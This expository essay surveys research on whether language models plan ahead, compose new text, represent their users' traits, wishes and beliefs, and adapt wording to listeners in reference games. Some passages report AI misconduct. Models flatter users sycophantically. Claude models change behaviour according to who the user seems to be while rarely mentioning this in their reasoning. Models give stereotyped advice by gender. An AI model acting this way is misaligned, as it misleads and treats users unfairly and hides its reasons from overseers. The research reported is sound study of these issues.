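In 2025 Anthropic researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers wanted to know whether the model had planned the rhyme in advance or had written most of the line before finding a word that fitted both the sense and the rhyme. They used a second network to break the model's internal activity down into features, which are patterns that each tend to go with one idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line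 break, before the model had written any of the second line.

The researchers then changed these features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to write a different line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, they inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the new line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. One of these poems began with the moon's gentle light, and its second line originally ended with "peaceful night". With "green" inserted, the model wrote a second line about a meadow instead. The earlier words in these lines changed along with the last one, so the model had been writing towards the word at the end.

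*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines a model as planning if it has an internal representation of a word or idea that causes it both to produce that word later and to produce earlier words that prepare for it. Being able to predict the later word from the model's internal activity is not enough, because the later output of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 is also predictable, and that program isn't planning.

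Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test uses the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so the model has to print "an" before the word that requires it. "A" is much more common than "an", so a program that only counted which word follows "is" would get this wrong. They tested several sizes of an open model, Qwen-3. The two smallest always chose "a". The version with 14 billion weights usually got "an" right, and features for "accountant" were active in it before it printed the article. Switching such features off made "an" less probable, and strengthening them in cases where a model had gone wrong made it more probable. Another test began "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Some of the smaller models could work out that one dog remained but didn't use that number in time to choose the verb, so they wrote "there are 1 dog".

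The evidence that models plan rhymes is less consistent. The Anthropic researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. In open models, the results depend on what counts as a plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that probes at the line break could predict the rhyme word well, especially in larger models. But a probe shows only that the information is there. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models the first lines of 985 couplets. The larger models found a rhyme more than half the time and had often identified it in advance, but the rhyme word had little influence on the words leading up to it.

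Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried the Anthropic experiment on four small open models with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion weights. Inserting a word's feature at the line break usually made that word the first word of the new line, without changing the rhyme. He then replaced all of the model's internal activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. These models seem to improvise. Jacopin doesn't think his results refute Anthropic's, since the models are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku and he had to find his features in a different way. He also points out that nobody outside Anthropic has been able to check the original experiment from end to end, because the model is not public.

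At least one large model sometimes composes a line towards its ending, and small models mostly don't. Improvising isn't copying either, and plenty of human conversation is improvised. The rhyme experiment is hard to reconcile with the word "haphazardly" in the 2021 description. Claude 3.5 Haiku still printed one token at a time according to probabilities, as the word-pair program does, but the probability of each word in the line depended partly on a word that hadn't appeared yet.

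### Familiar words in unfamiliar structures

Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". Philosophers call this systematicity, and usually explain it by compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words and how they are put together. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks either can't account for systematicity or do so only by implementing the sort of rule-governed symbol system that they were supposed to replace.

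A chatbot's training text contains almost every English construction, so asking it about Jerry and Paul can't settle whether it copies or composes. Millière and Buckner describe how researchers avoid this problem by training transformers from scratch on small artificial languages. For instance, they might include "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence, then test the network on sentences where "hedgehog" is the object. Because the researchers wrote the training text, they know it contains no such sentences.

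Transformers are almost perfect at putting a known word into a familiar structure, but at first they failed almost completely when the structure was new. A network trained on phrases like "the ball in the box on the table" couldn't handle a longer chain of such phrases. It also couldn't attach a phrase like "on the table" to the subject of a sentence if every such phrase in its training had been attached to the object. A person who had grasped the rule would find these cases easy, so the results suggested that the networks hadn't learned it.

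Later work found that the tests were partly at fault. The artificial languages contained accidental regularities, such as a structure that always appeared in the same place in the sentence, and the networks had learned those instead. When researchers removed the regularities without changing what the sentences meant, the networks did much better. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small made-up languages, so that it had to work out new rules from a few examples each time. It became as accurate as people on new instructions and made similar mistakes. Critics then showed that it failed on trivial variations, such as repeating an action more times than it had in training.

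Critics take such failures to show that the network has no real rule, but that depends on what counts as having one. A rule in a computer program works for any number of repetitions, whereas people lose track of long or deeply nested sentences, though not usually at the first step beyond what they have practised. These networks are also tiny compared with a chatbot, so their failures show how a transformer can go wrong, but not how often today's large models do.

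Researchers have also looked for the mechanisms a model would need to combine words. To follow a text in which Ann has the umbrella and Bob has the map, a model must keep track of who has what. Millière and Buckner report that researchers found internal tags in some language models that link each person to the right object. A mechanism like this, which the word-pair program lacks, works for any pair of names and objects, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

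### Remix or composition

A defender of the phrase "stochastic parrot" could reply that such a system should be expected to produce new text, since "stochastic" suggests that it randomly remixes what it has taken in, according to probabilities. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on novelty alone, as the word-pair program shows. But if every new arrangement of old material is a remix, then so is the mother's "It's raining, take an umbrella", because she learned every word of it from other people. The charge distinguishes models from people only if some possible output or mechanism would count as more than remixing.

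In an interview quoted by Inference Magazine, the AI researcher François Chollet grants that models learn small general procedures and don't just store text, but he thinks they can only fetch these procedures and can't build new ones on the spot. This is a much better version of the parrot charge, because it accepts that models can write the rhyming couplet and still identifies something they would be unable to do. It is also testable, and Chollet created a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI to test it. According to Inference Magazine, the best score was 35% at the time of the interview, but OpenAI's o3 model later reached 87.5%, with a great deal of computing power and extra training on puzzles of the same kind. The model may have fetched some of its solutions from that training. But if fetching can solve most of the puzzles in a test designed to defeat it, it is harder to say what models can't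 do on Chollet's view.

New mathematics is even harder to explain with the remix theory. If a model writes a correct proof of something that nobody had proved before and that most mathematicians expected to be false, its training text can't have contained the proof, and repeating the prevailing opinion in that text would have given the wrong answer.

A remixer that recombined text blindly could not find such a proof by luck, even with a checking program to throw out the failures. There are about 10<sup>4700</sup> strings of 1,000 tokens, and only a minute fraction of them are correct proofs of anything interesting, so the checker would have far too many candidates to work through. Whatever produces such a proof must strongly favour steps that lead toward one, which is a large part of what people mean by composing an argument.

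A model's proof can be new as a text even though its main idea comes from somebody else. The training text might have included the method in an obscure paper on another subject. A search for matching phrases could easily miss that source, because the same idea can appear in entirely different words.

The most useful evidence is about why a model chooses its words. A model is remixing if it chooses a phrase because similar phrases tend to follow what came before, and composing if it chooses the phrase to meet a requirement of the whole text, such as a rhyme or a valid proof. If it is composing, changing the requirement should also change the earlier words. Some cases will fall in between, and a model may do both in one reply, but researchers can test for the difference, even in the umbrella sentence. The chatbot has to print "an" before "umbrella". Suppose researchers found a feature for "umbrella"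 already active at the word "take" and replaced it with one for "raincoat". If the chatbot then wrote "take a raincoat", it had been choosing the article to suit a noun it planned to use, which is composing. If it still wrote "an" and then produced a noun that fit, it had been remixing.

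## What a model represents about its listener

The mother at the door mentioned the rain because she knew that her son was going out and hadn't seen the weather. A chatbot could recommend an umbrella to a user who is about to walk without knowing anything similar. A very simple program could do it by printing "take an umbrella" whenever the message contained "walk" and the forecast contained "rain". But it would give the same advice to a user who wrote "I'm driving, but my brother is going to walk."

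The information in a listener model has to affect the reply, be about the user herself and not just somebody mentioned in the text, and go beyond the wording of her messages. That wording is usually the only evidence a chatbot has about her. The network calculates its internal activity from the text, so that activity can't contain better evidence about her than the text does. But the network can go beyond the wording by using things it learned in training, such as that people called Emily are usually women, and by drawing conclusions, such as that someone who asks where to lock her bicycle isn't driving.

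### Reading a user's age, gender and class

The best-known search for a language model's representation of its listener is by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They studied Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chatbot with 13 billion weights that Meta released in 2023. Few real conversations come with reliable details about the user, so the researchers had chatbots play users of a given age, gender, education or social class. They then trained probes to predict each characteristic from Llama's internal activity. On new conversations the probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, while guessing among three social classes would be right about a third of the time.

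The researchers also used probes to steer the chatbot's replies. A probe of this kind finds a direction in the network's activity, such as one running from conversations with poorer users to conversations with richer ones. The researchers pushed the activity along that direction while the chatbot was replying, without changing the conversation, and the replies changed to suit a different sort of user. When the user asked about travelling to Hawaii, the flights the chatbot suggested depended on the social class the researchers had set.

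One of the researchers, Fernanda Viégas (2024), asked in a talk whether they had found "a world model or a word model". Their probe classed the writer of "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" as wealthy. The chatbot may have represented the user as rich, or the probe may have detected only a word associated with money. The results in *What gives you away* are hard to interpret for the same reason. Adding a luxury term such as "five-star" to a request changed the predicted social class in 6 of 10 cases, whereas adding a budget term such as "cheapest" changed it in only 1 of 16. People who ask for five-star hotels tend to have money, so the prediction could rest on a sensible inference about the user or only on an association between words.

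### What the wording alone gives away

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how accurately a classifier could identify the user's characteristics from wording alone. He trained it on the words, pairs of words and short runs of letters in the role-played conversations from the 2024 study. The classifier had no access to Llama. Its accuracy was between 0.92 and 0.98, and all the probes that Chen and colleagues had used to read the same characteristics scored within its margin of error. It was just as accurate when given only the user's side of the conversation.

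Garg calls the wording-only score the floor. He suggests asking how much of the distance between the floor and the best possible score a probe covers:

$$\text{share covered} = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{best possible} - \text{floor}}$$

For comparison, he reanalysed an earlier study that had used probes to read the locations of places around the world from Llama 2. The spelling of a place name gives some idea of where the place is, so the floor was 0.61. The probe on the largest model scored 0.91, which is (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 77%, of the way from the floor to a perfect score. The network therefore had information about places beyond what their spelling provides. For the characteristics of users, the floor is so close to 1 that a probe has hardly any room to score above it.

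Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy can neither establish that Llama has a listener model nor rule one out. The chatbots wrote the role-played conversations to reveal the characteristic in question, so a probe could detect it whether or not Llama models its listener. Similarly, a witness can name a man who is wearing a name badge whether or not she recognises him, so we can't tell from her answer whether she remembers him.

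A better test trains the probe on one kind of text and tests it on another, where the telltale words may differ. Garg's own classifier fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 when he trained it on GPT-3.5 conversations and tested it on Llama ones. In follow-up work, *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) took probes trained on role-played users and tested them on Reddit comments by real people. The probes matched the writers' stated gender 89.5% of the time. That is impressive for probes that weren't trained on real people's writing, but it would be more convincing alongside the score of a wording-only classifier trained and tested in the same way.

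Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on 2,500 messages in which users stated whether they were male or female, Black or White, rich or poor. Each message also mentioned somebody with different characteristics, such as a poor woman's rich neighbour, so a probe had to learn to tell the user's characteristics from the other person's. They then applied the probes to users who had given only a name or a job. In Magistral, a French model with 24 billion weights, the gender probe scored 0.989 on first names, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. When users mentioned their jobs, the three larger models tended to represent them as more female if more women do that job in the United States (correlations of 0.79 to 0.87).

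A classifier that had learned only from the wording of "I'm a woman" could not infer gender from "Emily" or "I'm a nurse". The network must have supplied the connection from its training. This connection is a stereotype, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found matching associations between jobs and gender in the training text of the one model whose text they could examine. But when the stereotype is applied to a user because she says she is a nurse, it is still information about her that she did not state. If the network uses that information, it has a crude model of its listener.

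### Changing the user inside the model

Causal tests are stronger evidence than probe scores because they show whether the network uses the information. They also rule out the conversation's wording as the explanation for a different reply, since researchers change only the network's internal activity.

In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues measured how a user's words affected the network's representation of the user, then edited that representation and measured how the replies to 120 requests changed. Editing it had the same effects as telling the chatbot outright what the user was like. As they gradually raised the user's social class in the representation, the chatbot recommended increasingly expensive things. According to the study's abstract, this analysis suggests that the "User Model" helps determine the chatbot's responses.

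Bouchaud and Ramaciotti got similar results when they steered their models. Pushing a model's activity along the direction for race shifted its guess about the user's parents' origin from Nigeria towards France, or the other way. They also found that ordinary advice varied with details about the user without any steering. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, suggested dance and Zumba twice as often to users with female-sounding names. GPT-5 refused over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", yet its career advice still varied with the sports listed in its notes on the user.

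Steering doesn't completely rule out the possibility that the network only models words. Pushing it towards "rich" might just make it write about expensive things, whoever is asking. One way to check would be to have the user ask what a penniless student in her novel would cook for dinner. If steering towards a higher social class made the model suggest lobster for the student, it would have changed only the topic. It would have changed the model's picture of the user if the student's dinner stayed cheap while the restaurants recommended to the user became more expensive.

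A model's representation of its listener can also be wrong, which makes it harder to study. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares the race researchers meant a message to suggest with the race the model inferred. Where the effects were statistically significant, the model's answers followed the inferred race more closely than the intended one, even after controlling for the message's readability. So a probe trained on users' true characteristics may miss what the model has inferred about them.

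*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's "revealed belief" as what the model assumes when it answers a further question. For instance, a chatbot that answers a question about renewing a driving licence with directions to an office in Tokyo has assumed that the user lives in Japan. The researchers, who work at Transluce, an organisation that studies the inner workings of AI systems, then trained a decoder. This is a copy of the chatbot that takes in the original's internal activity and answers questions about it, such as what nationality the original assumes the user has.

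On real conversations, the decoder for Llama-3.1-8B identified the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the chatbot directly. It matched the chatbot's revealed belief 73% of the time. These scores are far below those on role-played conversations, probably because real users reveal less about themselves. The researchers could test revealed belief only for gender, because the questions they tried for other characteristics produced strongly biased answers, whoever the user was.

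The researchers tested the decoder causally by adjusting the chatbot's internal activity until the decoder gave a different answer about the user, then checking whether the chatbot's behaviour changed too. A version of the decoder that read a single middle layer of the network could report the user's characteristics well, but adjustments made with it often changed the decoder's answer without much affecting the chatbot's behaviour. A version that read every layer did much better. In another experiment, the researchers strengthened small groups of units linked to France, India or South Korea and asked the chatbot for an imaginary Wikipedia biography of the user. The country in the biography tended to change, and the decoder's answer changed with it, although the decoder had not been trained on such edits.

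Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tried to extract what a model infers about its user from ordinary conversation. After each conversation, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 characteristics from income to emotional state. They then compressed the model's internal activity into 128 numbers and inserted these into a second copy that hadn't seen the conversation, so the numbers were its only source of information about that user. They trained the compression until the second copy gave nearly the same answers as the first.

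The researchers could then edit the numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed 78% of the targeted answers to the new value, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random change of the same size. But editing one characteristic also changed 37% of the answers about other characteristics. Most of the evidence concerns the model's answers to questions about the user, though Holmov and colleagues give examples where an edit changed a film recommendation or the hero of a story. They also found that changing whether the model took the user to have good intentions affected how often it refused harmful requests.

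Holmov and colleagues' results also cast doubt on much of the earlier work. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) had shown that models infer a user's characteristics from stereotypical cues placed in artificial conversations. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B as it read similar artificial conversations. These probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on artificial messages but only 0.43 on natural conversations, while probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on both. So the activity produced when a user says she is a woman may differ a good deal from the activity that builds up over a conversation in which she never mentions it.

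Most of these experiments used open models much smaller than today's leading chatbots, because researchers outside the companies can't examine the larger ones. Anthropic's researchers, writing on Transformer Circuits Thread, trained one network to describe a Claude model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. For models up to Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions became more informative with training and mentioned traits of the user such as gender. The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so this is weaker evidence than an edit that changes a reply.

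Some models also adjust to particular people. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models the names, email addresses and backgrounds of 280 users, some of them well-known AI researchers. When the user appeared to be Emily Bender, who co-wrote the 2021 parrot paper, Claude was suspicious of borderline requests 14 percentage points more often than with ordinary users. The effects measured for individuals at the extremes of such a long list are probably too large, and the average shifts were small. But users with unknown names who shared the famous users' employers produced smaller shifts, so the models were responding partly to the individual. The models mentioned the user's identity in less than 1% of the reasoning the researchers checked.

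### What the user wants

The mother's advice depended less on her son's age or sex than on what he was about to do. A model of the listener limited to demographic facts would be a poor guide to what to say. For example, someone who shows a friend a birdhouse she built may want to hear that it is good, or to learn what is wrong with it before she builds another.

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested whether models represent the kind of response a user wants. He wrote pairs of messages that ended the same way, with the user presenting something she had made and saying that it worked. In one message, she first said that she was proud of it. In the other, she first asked for blunt criticism. The messages covered 60 objects and used eight wordings for each wish. Kwon trained a probe on seven pairs of wordings and tested it on the eighth, repeating this so that each pair was held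 out once.

A classifier that counted words scored 0.48 on the unfamiliar wordings, no better than chance, while the probe scored 1.00 in all six models, which came from four families. The 2024 study lacked this comparison. Word counting is a weak baseline, and a program with a good list of synonyms might have done better. But recognising that two differently worded remarks express the same wish goes beyond surface wording. The probe also worked on two models that had only been pretrained, so post-training isn't needed to produce this information.

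In a harder version, the user never said what she wanted and gave only the setting, such as that the object was a birthday present for her mother or was going into her portfolio. The probe was right 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, against 65% for the word counter. Users who wanted praise tended to have the kinder-sounding settings, so Kwon also wrote messages that separated the two. A probe trained on warm messages still worked on neutral ones, though less well (63% to 83%).

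The models didn't always act on this information. Kwon counted a reply to a proud user as fitting if it gave no unsolicited feedback. Three of the six models often gave such feedback, as the first column of figures shows. The second column gives the share of fitting replies after he steered the model towards the wish for recognition.

| Model | Fitting replies, unsteered | Fitting replies, steered |
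|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.93 | 0.96 |

For the last three models, the improvement is within the margin of error. In the smallest Qwen model, a probe could identify what the user wanted perfectly at the 24th layer, but Kwon's steering had almost no effect there and worked only from about the 28th. Telling the model explicitly what the user wanted worked nearly as well as steering (0.93), but telling it to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered the share of fitting replies to 0.45.

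Several of Kwon's results limit the claim. In two of the three models where steering helped most, it stopped unwanted feedback but also suppressed most of the criticism that other users had asked for. He thinks the wish he inserted overrode the one in the message, but steering may partly have made the models less likely to criticise at all. A probe could also distinguish users who wanted support from users who wanted a solution, but steering between those two wishes worked no better than pushing the activity in a random direction. The messages were also short and invented. The experiments give good evidence that these models represent whether a user wants praise or criticism, and weaker evidence that this representation normally guides their replies.

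A model may also act on a wish that the user doesn't have. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe what a user probably wanted. For questions about personal conflicts and similar problems, the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions was "seeking validation". The researchers trained probes on such assumptions and used them to steer the models. This changed how sycophantic the replies were, meaning how much they flattered users or agreed with them too readily. The result suggests that a model's account of its assumptions is connected to how it writes.

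Cheng and colleagues also asked people what they wanted from such questions, and found that they expected more objective information from an AI than from another person asked the same thing. The researchers suggest that models learn from conversations between humans and don't adjust for this difference. If so, the chatbot does represent its listener, but as someone talking to another person rather than to an AI.

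### What the user believes

The son at the door didn't know it was raining. To account for this, the mother had to keep his view of the weather separate from her own. Psychologists study this ability, part of what they call theory of mind, with false-belief tests. In a typical test, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam reads the label but has never seen inside the bag. A child who says Sam expects chocolate has distinguished what Sam believes from what is true. Most children can do this by about age five.

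The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 such tasks. A model got credit for a task only if it also answered correctly when the character's belief was true and when the contents and label were swapped. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks in 2023, about as many as six-year-old children. The same year, the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to the stories could make a model fail. When he made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam expected chocolate, apparently because it had learned what usually comes next in this kind of story. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people on false beliefs but worse at recognising when someone had unknowingly said something hurtful. Its answers to further questions suggested that it often reached the right conclusion but did not commit to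 it.

These models are now old, so their mistakes are weak evidence about current ones. Ullman's method is still useful, because a model that tracks beliefs should change its answer when Sam can see the popcorn. In 2025 Nikhil Prakash and colleagues looked for the mechanism that tracks beliefs in Llama-3-70B, using stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. They found that the network attached internal tags to the characters, containers and drinks, and used them to look up what each character believed. If one character could see the other, the network added a tag that let it include the second character's actions in what the first one knew. When the researchers altered the tags, the model's answers about beliefs changed as predicted. A system that only remembered how such stories usually end would not need these tags.

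A model can keep track of what someone believes and still fail to use that belief to predict what they will do. *SimpleToM*, a 2024 set of tests by Yuling Gu and colleagues, includes a story about a shopper who picks up a sealed tin of crisps that have gone mouldy. Models nearly always answered that she didn't know about the mould, but they were much worse at predicting that she would pay for the crisps. Kwon compares this with his own finding that models can represent a wish without acting on it.

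Unlike Sam and the shopper, who are characters in stories, a chatbot's listener is the person typing, and her mistaken beliefs are often hidden in her questions. Cheng and colleagues included a set of cancer questions that each assume something false. One came from a woman asking about plans after her husband's bowel surgery. When asked to rate how far the user was right, from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave her a 1 and called her premise completely reasonable. It correctly inferred that she wanted practical information about timing, but didn't notice that she was mistaken. This is a single example, and the model may have missed her mistake because it lacked the medical knowledge, not because it was unable to represent a false belief.

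Conversation allows a more demanding test, because a speaker can find out what the listener believes. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Jared Moore and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people and OpenAI's o1-preview could persuade a listener to choose a particular proposal by revealing selected facts about it. The best facts to reveal depended on what the listener already knew and wanted. o1-preview did better than people when the persuaders were told this at the start, but people did better by 11 percentage points when the persuaders had to find it out, largely because people thought to ask.

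The other party in that game was a program that always drew rational conclusions. In a 2026 follow-up, Moore's team also had models try to persuade real people. The models did better than human persuaders, even when nobody had told the models what the other person knew or wanted. Arguments that work on most people don't need to be tailored to the listener, so a chatbot's success in changing someone's mind is poor evidence that it kept track of what that person believed.

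## Whether a model chooses its words so as to be understood

The mother at the door said "umbrella" because she expected her son to know what she meant. If he had picked up the walking stick next to the umbrella, she would have said, "No, the umbrella." A language model could represent a lot about its listener without doing either of these things. Information about a user might affect what the model recommends, but not how it words the recommendation or how it responds when the user misunderstands.

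Speakers show that they expect to be understood by choosing words based on how their particular listener will interpret them, checking whether the listener understood them as intended, and correcting any misunderstanding. Researchers can test language models for each of these behaviors.

Asking a chatbot whether it expects to be understood would tell us little. It would probably say yes whether or not any such expectation affected its choice of words. Its training text contains many examples of people saying they hope they have been clear, and post-training tends to favour replies that sound considerate.

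### Picking the word that will work

*Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) set out what psychologists now call the Rational Speech Act model. Suppose a speaker and a listener both see a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker wants the listener to pick out one shape, and may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

The model starts with an imaginary listener who takes words literally. When he hears a word, he considers every object it is true of equally likely. If a word $w$ is true of $|w|$ objects, he picks the right one with probability $1/|w|$, which is 1 for "green" and 1/2 for "square". The speaker then chooses among the words that are true of the object $o$, in proportion to how well each would work on this listener:

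$$P(w \mid o) = \frac{1/|w|}{\sum_{w' \text{ true of } o} 1/|w'|}$$

A speaker who means the green square therefore says "green" with probability 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3, and "square" with probability 1/3. A speaker who means the blue square says "blue" or "square" with probability 1/2 each, because each word is true of two objects.

A listener who expects speakers to choose words in this way can do better than the literal one. He uses Bayes' rule, which combines how likely each object was to come up in the first place with how likely a speaker who meant it would be to use the word:

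$$P(o \mid w) \propto P(w \mid o)\,P(o)$$

Suppose the speaker is equally likely to mean any of the three objects, and the listener hears "square". A speaker who meant the blue square would say this with probability 1/2, and one who meant the green square with probability 1/3. Dividing each by their total, 5/6, gives 0.6 for the blue square and 0.4 for the green one. The listener favours the blue square because a speaker who meant the green one would probably have said "green".

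Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people online. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for an object, and another bet on which object a speaker meant by a word. A third group bet on which object a speaker meant by a word they didn't know, which measured how much each object stood out regardless of the word. The model's predictions correlated almost perfectly with the first group's bets (0.98) and the second group's (0.99). The second correlation fell to 0.87 without the cases where the model predicted 0 or 100.

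In the full version of the model, words can also have a cost, such as the effort of saying them:

$$P(w \mid o) \propto e^{\alpha\,[\ln(1/|w|)\, -\, \text{cost}(w)]}$$

α sets how strongly the speaker prefers the best word. With α = 1 and equal costs, this gives the same probabilities as the simpler formula. If "green" were harder to say, with an extra cost of ln 2 (about 0.69), the speaker would say "green" and "square" equally often.

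The formula describes a speaker's choices, not how the speaker makes them. A speaker could say "green" two-thirds of the time by working out how the listener would take each word, or from a habit of naming whatever is unusual. People may start with such reasoning and turn it into habit. *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning* explores the idea that speakers practise on an internal model of a listener until they no longer need to reason each time. In simulations, speakers trained this way quickly produced effective, concise descriptions.

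One way to tell reasoning from habit is to change the listener. Suppose the speaker knows that the listener can't tell blue from green. If the speaker says "green", the listener has to guess among all three objects and picks the right one with probability 1/3. If the speaker says "square", the probability is still 1/2. By the same formula, a speaker who means the green square should now say "square" with probability 0.6 and "green" with probability 0.4. A speaker who names the unusual colour out of habit would still say "green" two-thirds of the time.

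The philosopher Gvoždiak (2025) argues in *Pragmatics beyond humans* that models of this sort suit language models better than traditional theories based on human communication do, because they treat speaking as optimisation. This makes them convenient for testing chatbots, but it also means that a chatbot's words can fit such a model without any intention behind them.

### How people come to need fewer words

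The best word also depends on what two people have already said to each other. Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, give the example of a patient who at first asks a nurse for "the medicine for my back pain in a small blue medicine bottle". After a week, the patient just asks for "back meds". The short phrase works because the two have built up common ground.

In 1986 the psychologists Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs studied this with a matching task that researchers still use. One person, the director, has a set of figures in a certain order and describes them one at a time. The other, the matcher, has to put the same figures in that order without seeing the director's set. They then repeat the task with the figures in a new order. Because the figures have no obvious names, the pair has to invent some. A figure may start as "the one that looks like an amber-orange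 colored dinosaur" and end up as "the dinosaur". Psychologists call a temporary agreement between partners on how to refer to something a conceptual pact.

*Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (2019) notes that how much people shorten their descriptions depends on evidence that the matcher understands, not only on practice. In *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), 163 pairs of people played a similar game. The matchers became faster at picking out figures in general, and especially figures that the pair had already discussed.

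*From partners to populations* (2021) describes another version, in which a newcomer replaces the listener after six rounds. The newcomer may not know what "the dinosaur" refers to, so a speaker who is thinking of the newcomer should go back to a fuller description.

### Whether models shorten their descriptions

Hua and Artzi had five models that accept pictures play this kind of game, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. The model described one of four similar pictures to a listener, played by GPT-4, and then found out which one the listener had picked. Each picture came up six times. People shorten their descriptions as the game goes on, but GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer ones. The other two models mostly repeated themselves.

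When Hua and Artzi told the models to give no more information than the listener needed, GPT-4 and Claude shortened their messages but kept introducing new words. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude behaved like people only when told explicitly to shorten their messages and reuse words from earlier ones. As a listener, however, GPT-4 followed people's descriptions about as well as a person would, even as the descriptions got shorter.

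Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, replaced the pictures with the names of everyday objects, such as a dustpan, which the speaker had to describe without using the name. The models still failed to become more concise, so their trouble was not with seeing the pictures. The researchers then used television scripts to train two open models, Gemma and Llama, to prefer a short later mention of something to a repeat of the longer first one. Over six rounds, Gemma's messages fell from 42.1 to 31.0 characters and Llama's from 48.4 to 41.6. People's messages fell to 17.3 characters, excluding the 35.5% of participants who seemed to think they had to keep changing their descriptions.

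Models can therefore learn to shorten their messages. But a model could learn from this training that later mentions should be shorter than first ones, and apply that rule without tracking whether anyone has understood. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes a training method closer to the Rational Speech Act model. The method trains models both to get the listener to pick the right picture and to keep messages short, and it also led them to form conventions.

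Newer models do learn from earlier rounds, but they mostly don't learn to use fewer words. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had partners take turns describing ten abstract figures, each of which appeared five times. Between the first round and the last, pairs of people improved from 81% to 93% correct and cut their descriptions from 20 words to 6. Pairs of GPT-5 copies improved from 56% to 99%, but only shortened their descriptions from 58 words to 56. The copies must have used what happened in earlier rounds, because they would have done better at the start if they understood each other automatically.

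Pairs of one person and one GPT-5 did much worse, with accuracy rising from 54% to about 70%. GPT-5 tended to describe a figure as an arrangement of shapes, whereas people said what it looked like. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use comparisons and to shorten its messages as the game went on. A description that began as "leaping dancer" followed by a long list of triangles could end as just "leaping dancer". The mixed pairs became as brief as pairs of people but remained less accurate, so message length had not been the only problem.

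In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on pictures of baskets. When told to be informative but concise, pairs of GPT-5.5 copies used an average of 710 words to match twelve baskets. When told bluntly to get down to a few words, they used 76% fewer. By the fifth round they needed fewer than three words per basket, and still placed 97.5% correctly. The two prompts differed in other ways too, so the instruction about length may not account for the whole difference. But GPT-5.5 can clearly use short names successfully, and its partner's understanding of the long ones was not what led it to start.

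Unlike a person, a language model saves no effort by using fewer words. In the Rational Speech Act model, a speaker who can produce words without effort has no reason to drop any of them, and Jones and colleagues make a similar point about GPT-5. Long descriptions are therefore weak evidence that a model ignores its reader. But a human reader has to read all those words, so a speaker who took the reader into account would try to use fewer.

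Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tested more directly whether a model's descriptions depend on its partner. They compared the wording shared by real partners with the wording shared by speakers from different pairs who had described the same figure at about the same stage of the game. If partners develop their own names for things, real partners should share more. Among people, the odds that a turn contained shared wording were about seven times as high for real partners. Among GPT-5 copies, about 98% of turns contained shared wording whether or not the speakers had been partners.

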